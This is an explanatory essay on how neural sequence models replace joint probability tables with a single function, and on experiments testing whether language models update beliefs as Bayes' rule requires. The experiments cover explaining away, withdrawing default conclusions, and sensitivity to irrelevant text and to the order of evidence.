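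## Do neural networks avoid the exponential cost, and do they update coherently?

A language model's variables are the positions in a text, so it needs no separate variable for each fact about the world. Any fact that someone can put into words, such as a report of a turkey, can go into the text. The model defines a joint distribution over all possible texts. With 100,000 different tokens, which are words or pieces of words, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) calculated that even for ten consecutive words from a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a full table has 10⁵⁰ − 1 free parameters.

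### One function in place of the table

The chain rule expresses the probability of a text as a product of factors, each the probability of one token given the tokens before it. This alone saves nothing, because the last factor of a 1,000-token text needs a separate distribution for each of 10⁴⁹⁹⁵ possible beginnings. A neural sequence model computes all the factors with one function, which takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for each possible next token. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are the same for every beginning. Llama-3.1-70B, which wrote the probabilistic programs for Wong and colleagues, has about 70 billion parameters whether the text has ten tokens or a thousand. The next-token probabilities add up to 1 for every beginning, so the probabilities of all texts do too.

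The idea goes back to Yoshua and Samy Bengio's *Modeling High-Dimensional Discrete Data with Multi-Layer Neural Networks* and its journal version, *Taking on the Curse of Dimensionality in Joint Distributions Using Neural Networks* (2000). They extended a model by Brendan Frey that computes each factor by converting a weighted sum of the earlier variables to a probability. For ten yes/no variables, Frey's model needs 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 numbers, while the joint table needs 1,023.

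A weighted sum cannot represent facts that matter only in combination. Suppose the third variable is true exactly when two coins land on different sides. The sum would have to be high for heads-tails and tails-heads, and low for heads-heads and tails-tails. This is impossible because the first two sums add up to the same total as the last two, whatever the weights.

Bengio and Bengio put hidden units between the earlier variables and the output. In the coin example, one hidden unit can respond when at least one coin shows heads, and another when both do. The output then gives the right answer if it weights the first unit positively and the second negatively. The factors also share hidden units, so the network can use a unit computed from the first four variables in the fifth factor and every later one. With a fixed number of hidden units per variable, the number of parameters grows only with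 the square of the number of variables.

They tested the method on several small data sets. One had 2,000 training cases of DNA sequences, each described by 180 yes/no features. A joint table for those features would need about 1.5 × 10⁵⁴ entries. Another data set described mushrooms by 22 features. The scores below are the average negative logarithm of the probability each model gave to new cases, so lower is better.

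| Model | DNA | Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 100.4 | 47.0 |
| Bayesian network with tables | 108.1 | 44.7 |
| Frey's model | 83.2 | 42.5 |
| Neural network, all connections | 120.0 | 33.6 |
| Neural network, some connections removed | 82.9 | 31.3 |

On the DNA data, the network with all its connections did worse than naive Bayes, presumably because 2,000 cases were too few to estimate so many weights. A version without connections between pairs of variables that looked independent in the training data did better, so assuming some independence helped even though the network did not require it.

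### What takes the place of independence

A Bayesian network is small because its builder assumes that some variables are irrelevant to others. Current language models instead use every earlier token in the context window as input to every prediction. Their design assumes that the true conditional probabilities are close to some function that a network of their size can compute and that training can find. Bengio and Bengio point out that a network with enough hidden units should be able to approximate any distribution, so the real limit is the amount of data.

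Any collection of text covers a tiny share of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, so training can succeed only if similar beginnings have similar continuations. Such smoothness is natural for quantities like temperature, but Bengio and colleagues warn that changing a single word can change the answer drastically. To deal with this, the network in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent, 2000) learns a list of numbers for each word, and words with similar uses get similar lists. A sentence that never occurred in the training text then gets a high probability if its words resemble those of a sentence that did.

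This is useful for most words, but it can cause errors with exceptions. A model that has learned that geese, ducks and swans fly will tend to predict that turkeys do too, until it has trained on enough text about turkeys to distinguish them.

The smoothness assumption is also harder to inspect than a graph. In the burglar alarm network, anyone can see from the arrows that the neighbours' calls stop mattering once the owner knows that the alarm sounded. A language model with 70 billion parameters doesn't record such a judgement in any one place. To find out whether it treats the calls as irrelevant, somebody has to ask it in many wordings and compare the answers.

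### Questions that remain expensive

A sequence model gives the next token's probability in a single evaluation, and the probability of a complete text by multiplying the factors. Other questions require adding up the probabilities of many texts. These figures again assume 100,000 tokens:

| Question | Texts to add up |
|---|---|
| What comes next after a known beginning? | none |
| How probable is this complete text? | none |
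| Which three tokens are missing between two known passages? | 10¹⁵ |
| What is the fifth token from here, if the next four are unknown? | 10²⁰ |
| What is the last of 1,000 tokens, if all the others are unknown? | 10⁴⁹⁹⁵ |

A program that tried a million possibilities a second would need about 32 years to fill in the three missing tokens. It has to try them all because the later passage is evidence about the missing tokens, but each of the model's factors predicts a token only from the tokens before it. Bengio and Bengio acknowledged this limitation and suggested putting variables that are often missing at the end of the order, where the program can leave out their factors. That works only if the same variables are missing each time.

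No method can avoid exponential computation in general, because a sequence model can encode a logic problem, just as a Bayesian network can. Suppose the first 100 tokens are fair coin tosses that set the 100 true/false variables of a logical formula, and the next token is "yes" if those values make the formula true. A small network can compute the probability of that last token given the first 100, using one hidden unit to check each clause. But finding the overall probability of "yes" means counting the formula's solutions.

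Peharz notes that inference is generally hard in neural models of whole distributions. Networks that learn only one conditional distribution are limited to fewer kinds of predictions. For example, a network trained to predict a disease from symptoms cannot be used to compute the probability of one symptom given another.

Users of language models avoid most of this computation by putting the evidence before the question. Someone who wants to know whether a turkey flies writes "it is a turkey" first, and the model answers by continuing the text. But the model conditions on the text rather than on the fact it reports. "It is a bird. It is a turkey." and "It is a turkey. It is a bird." state the same facts in a different order, and the rules of probability don't require the same continuation after both. A model can therefore have a coherent distribution over texts and still give incoherent probabilities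 about birds, and whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

### Comparison with Bayes' rule

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had language models act as a flight-booking assistant. A simulated traveller has one of 624 possible sets of fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller chose. After each round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights. With only 624 possibilities, a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly, starting with all of them equally likely. Random guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

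| Assistant | Correct after round 1 | Correct after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People (48 of the travellers) | 39% | 47% |
| Exact Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Language models did not improve meaningfully when they were asked to reason step by step, shown the flights as plain numbers, or run for 30 rounds. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, they often fell back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

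Training helped a great deal. Gemma 2 9B reached 61 per cent after training on examples in which the assistant always recommended the flight the traveller chose, and 76 per cent after training on the Bayesian program's recommendations, many of which were wrong. The program's recommendations probably worked better because they can be inferred from the evidence so far, while the traveller's true choice in an early round often cannot. Models trained in this way also did better at recommending hotels and at a web-shopping task with real products, so they had learned more than the flight problem.

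*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined what the training had changed. Gemma trained on the Bayesian program picked the program's preferred flight in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 69 per cent for the version trained on true choices and close to chance for the untrained version. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained version. When the Bayesian-trained version was wrong, it usually favoured the program's second choice over its last.

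The researchers could also estimate the traveller's preferences from the activity of Gemma's middle layers, more accurately in the Bayesian-trained version. Transferring that version's internal estimates to the other version improved its recommendations, but not to the level of the Bayesian-trained version. The two versions therefore differed both in their estimates and in how they used them.

Models can also update in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families 100 tosses of a biased coin and asked them after each toss to predict the next one. If every bias is equally likely at first, the correct probability of heads after h heads in t tosses is (h + 1)/(t + 2), or about 0.73 after 15 heads in 20. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but small models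 stayed too close to one half and large ones often went too far towards 0 or 1.

Part of the overshoot may come from how the question measured belief, since the researchers used the probability the model gave to the answer "heads". Someone who wants to predict the next toss correctly should always answer "heads" when the coin favours heads, even if the probability of heads is only 0.73. A model could therefore give that answer an extreme probability without holding an extreme belief about the coin.

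*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that language models playing games with hidden information updated their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires in early rounds, but drifted away from it over longer play. In the early rounds, the beliefs that researchers extracted from inside the network followed Bayes' rule more closely than the models' stated beliefs did.

### Explaining away

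*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared four older models with 48 students on problems with two independent causes of one effect. In one problem, high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. The models and students rated the probability of one cause from 0 to 100, given information about the effect and the other cause. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away, meaning that when the effect was present, they rated one cause as less probable if the other was also present. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro instead treated the presence of one cause as evidence for the other.

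Most newer models explain away strongly. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) tested more than 20 models on the same 11 questions. People judged a cause to be only about 0.1 less probable when the other cause was present than when it was absent, while most models showed a much larger drop. Most models, unlike people, also treated the two causes as independent when they had no information about the effect.

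The problems state no probabilities, so a larger drop is not necessarily more accurate. Suppose each cause is present half the time and the effect has occurred. If each cause always produces the effect and nothing else does, the probability of one cause should be 1 when the other is absent and 0.5 when it is present. If each cause produces the effect only half the time and unlisted causes produce it with probability 0.4, the probability should fall only from about 0.64 to 0.55. People seem to allow for unlisted causes, while most of the models treat the stated causes as nearly the only ones. People's weak explaining away may therefore be reasonable, but their failure to keep the causes independent contradicts what the researchers had told them.

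Adding irrelevant sentences to the problems weakened explaining away in many models, and asking for step-by-step reasoning largely restored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results hardly changed across all eight versions of the test, which varied the wording, the irrelevant text and the request for reasoning.

### Withdrawing a default conclusion

Models from 2023 and 2024 could handle exceptions when given all the facts at once. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 of them on standard patterns from non-monotonic logic, including the rule that what is normal for penguins overrides what is normal for birds. Claude 3 Opus was right on 96.5 per cent of the uncontroversial patterns. But many models seemed to confuse "birds fly" with "all birds fly" when asked about strict deduction.

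Giving up a conclusion already stated is harder. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests this with 900 generated conversations that reveal facts one at a time. For example, a model might be told that tools are normally titanium and that a Zibber is a tool, asked whether the Zibber is titanium, and then told that it is an exception. The invented words prevent the model from answering from memory, and a program computes the correct answer at every step.

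The first column below shows how much more accurate each model was when a new fact supported its current "yes" than when the fact counted against it. The second shows how often each model kept its initial answer even though the correct answer had changed.

| Model | Accuracy gap (percentage points) | Kept its initial answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 48% |
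| Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning | 1 | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55 | 19% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9 | 5% |

GPT-5.1, run without extended reasoning, answered correctly in only 3.5 per cent of cases where a new fact counted against its "yes". Its gap was smaller, at 25 points, in problems where properties pass down a hierarchy of classes. Qwen3-32B lost almost all its bias on the default rules when it reasoned at length before answering, so the bias is not a fixed limit of the model.

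GPT-5-mini correctly labelled such a fact as weakening the conclusion 95 per cent of the time, but gave the right answer about the conclusion itself only 20 per cent of the time. The program had determined that these conclusions no longer followed, so "still yes" was wrong here, although a claim can in general become less probable and still be probable.

The answers also depended on the order of the questions. When the researchers asked about the effect of the new fact before asking about the conclusion, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on the effect fell from 97 to 26 per cent.

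### Irrelevant text

A model that ignores relevant facts may still correctly ignore irrelevant ones. In the conversations about class hierarchies, GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B wrongly changed their answers after fewer than 1 per cent of the irrelevant facts, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so after 36 per cent.

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of random invented words before questions from four standard tests and compared the answers with those to the questions alone. Models attempted each question 20 times in each condition, with no extended reasoning or as little as the model allowed. The table below gives the results for MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and the last two columns exclude an estimate of the variation due to chance.

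| Model | Accuracy without the text | Change in accuracy | Average change per question, up or down | Average fall in the worst-hit tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed for most models because the text improved some answers and worsened others. The affected questions differed from model to model, with no correlation on average. Answers were somewhat more likely to change when the model was already uncertain, but the uncertainty did not predict whether they would improve or worsen.

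More reasoning reduced the instability in these tests, but it does not always help. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that distractors resembling the question made models reason for longer and answer less accurately. Models mistook these distractors for useful information, and random words do not lead to that mistake.

### The order of the evidence

Order makes no difference to conditioning, which discards the same rows either way. Language models often lack this property.

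- *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* tests it by placing one piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among nine neutral items.
- *Elicitation Matters* tests it with measurements of an unknown function.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), the same piece of evidence moved the stated belief further when it came first in four model versions, including Qwen3 with and without written reasoning. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), the language model could end in different states depending on the order of the measurements, while a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for estimating functions, reached the same final state in any order.

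Samanta and colleagues also found that models could give different probabilities for the same coin tosses depending on whether the tosses arrived in one message or one at a time. The difference shrank as model size increased.

Even the order of the questions can change a model's answers. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares language models with people who had stated their prior probabilities, likelihoods and revised probabilities in different orders. In one order, all 210 of Claude's revised probabilities were exactly 1. In another, their median was 0.95. This difference is important because conditioning can never lower a probability of 1. Order also had a large effect on GPT-4o (r = 0.54) and a smaller one on people (r = 0.33).

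### Incoherence or conversational cues?

These results may mean that the models have no stable probabilities about the world, only answers that vary with the wording. Or the models may be reasonably treating the wording as evidence, since people usually mention a fact because they think it matters, and often put their strongest point first. A reader who learns that someone chose to write "Tweety is a brown bird" learns slightly more than that Tweety is brown. The three prisoners puzzle depends on the same distinction between a fact and someone reporting it.

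On the second interpretation, one coherent distribution can give different answers when the same facts come in a different order. This interpretation fits the common-effect problems well, because their prompts leave open whether unlisted causes exist. It may also explain some of the influence of irrelevant sentences, since people normally have a reason for adding a sentence to a problem.

This explanation fits the other results less well. Random invented words are not evidence about the answer to an academic question, and the order in which a researcher asks for a prior and a likelihood is not evidence about the case. An explicit statement that a Zibber is an exception leaves little room for interpretation. Samanta and colleagues also had models judge who was in the wrong in social conflicts. Models that talked with the person describing the conflict sided with that person more than models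 that only read the same evidence did.

An experiment could separate the two interpretations by including a statement in the prompt that the facts are in random order. The order is then no longer evidence, so any effect it still has is an error.
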